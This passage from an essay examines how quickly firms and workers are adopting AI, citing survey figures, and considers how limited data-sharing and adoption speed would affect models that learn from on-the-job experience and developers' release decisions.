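A model might learn to do a job long before most firms let it do that job. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that by August the share ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. Because large firms are more likely to use AI,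 the share of workers at firms that use it is higher than the share of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function during the winter, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

These figures should not be combined with older ones into a single trend because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, it asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services; it now asks about any business function, which includes far more uses (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve also found that firms had predicted their own adoption well in the first half of 2025. If their predictions are still accurate, the share of firms using AI will rise by a few points in six months, which is steady rather than explosive growth.

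Individuals seem to have adopted AI faster than firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, but some of the gap probably comes from employees who use AI without any decision by their firm.

How much firms use AI is also different from how much it affects them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

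Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people cite slow adoption mostly to excuse abilities the models lack. Firms hire people all the time, and skilled immigrants find work quickly in unfamiliar economies. A truly capable AI should be easier to hire than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the employer could test it first. The amount of code merged per engineer each day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, which gives his view some support. But an AI company is unusually willing to adopt AI, while a bank or a hospital has to satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for mistakes. The survey figures fit either explanation, since firms would report low use and little effect whether the models were inadequate or the firms were slow to adopt them.

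Even the share of firms that use AI overstates how much experience a developer can pool, because the developer learns from a firm only if the firm allows it to train on the work and someone records how the work turned out. Davidson notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. If only one copy in ten worked under an agreement that allowed training, the developer would learn from only 1,000 of 10,000 copies, and gathering the experience in the illustration would take 2.3 years instead of 83 days.

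Davidson expects money to overcome most of this reluctance, but the Forethought essay gives an example of how payment might fail. Three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year from the sandwich industry. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third company would take $4 of that because the others couldn't do without it. The two sellers would share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they earned before. And if all three sold, at least one would receive no more than $3, so it could earn more by holding out. All three could therefore refuse a deal that would make them all better off. Davidson thinks an AI that trains on one company's data and works only for that company would avoid much of the problem but give up much of the benefit of pooling data.

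Slow adoption would mainly delay the economic effects in Davidson's scenario, since the main advances happen inside a data centre and a developer could build a very capable model before most firms noticed. In Patel's scenario, it would also delay the model's gains in ability, because the model improves when people use it.

A developer would also lose out by keeping its best model to itself. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel points out that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly at work, a rival's weaker model could have spent those four months learning from customers. He expects developers to release models earlier as a result, and perhaps to offer discounts to firms that let the models learn from their work. He also now expects a leading developer to pull further ahead, since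 the best model would attract the most useful work. In December 2025 he had thought this unlikely, because earlier advantages of the same kind, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition.
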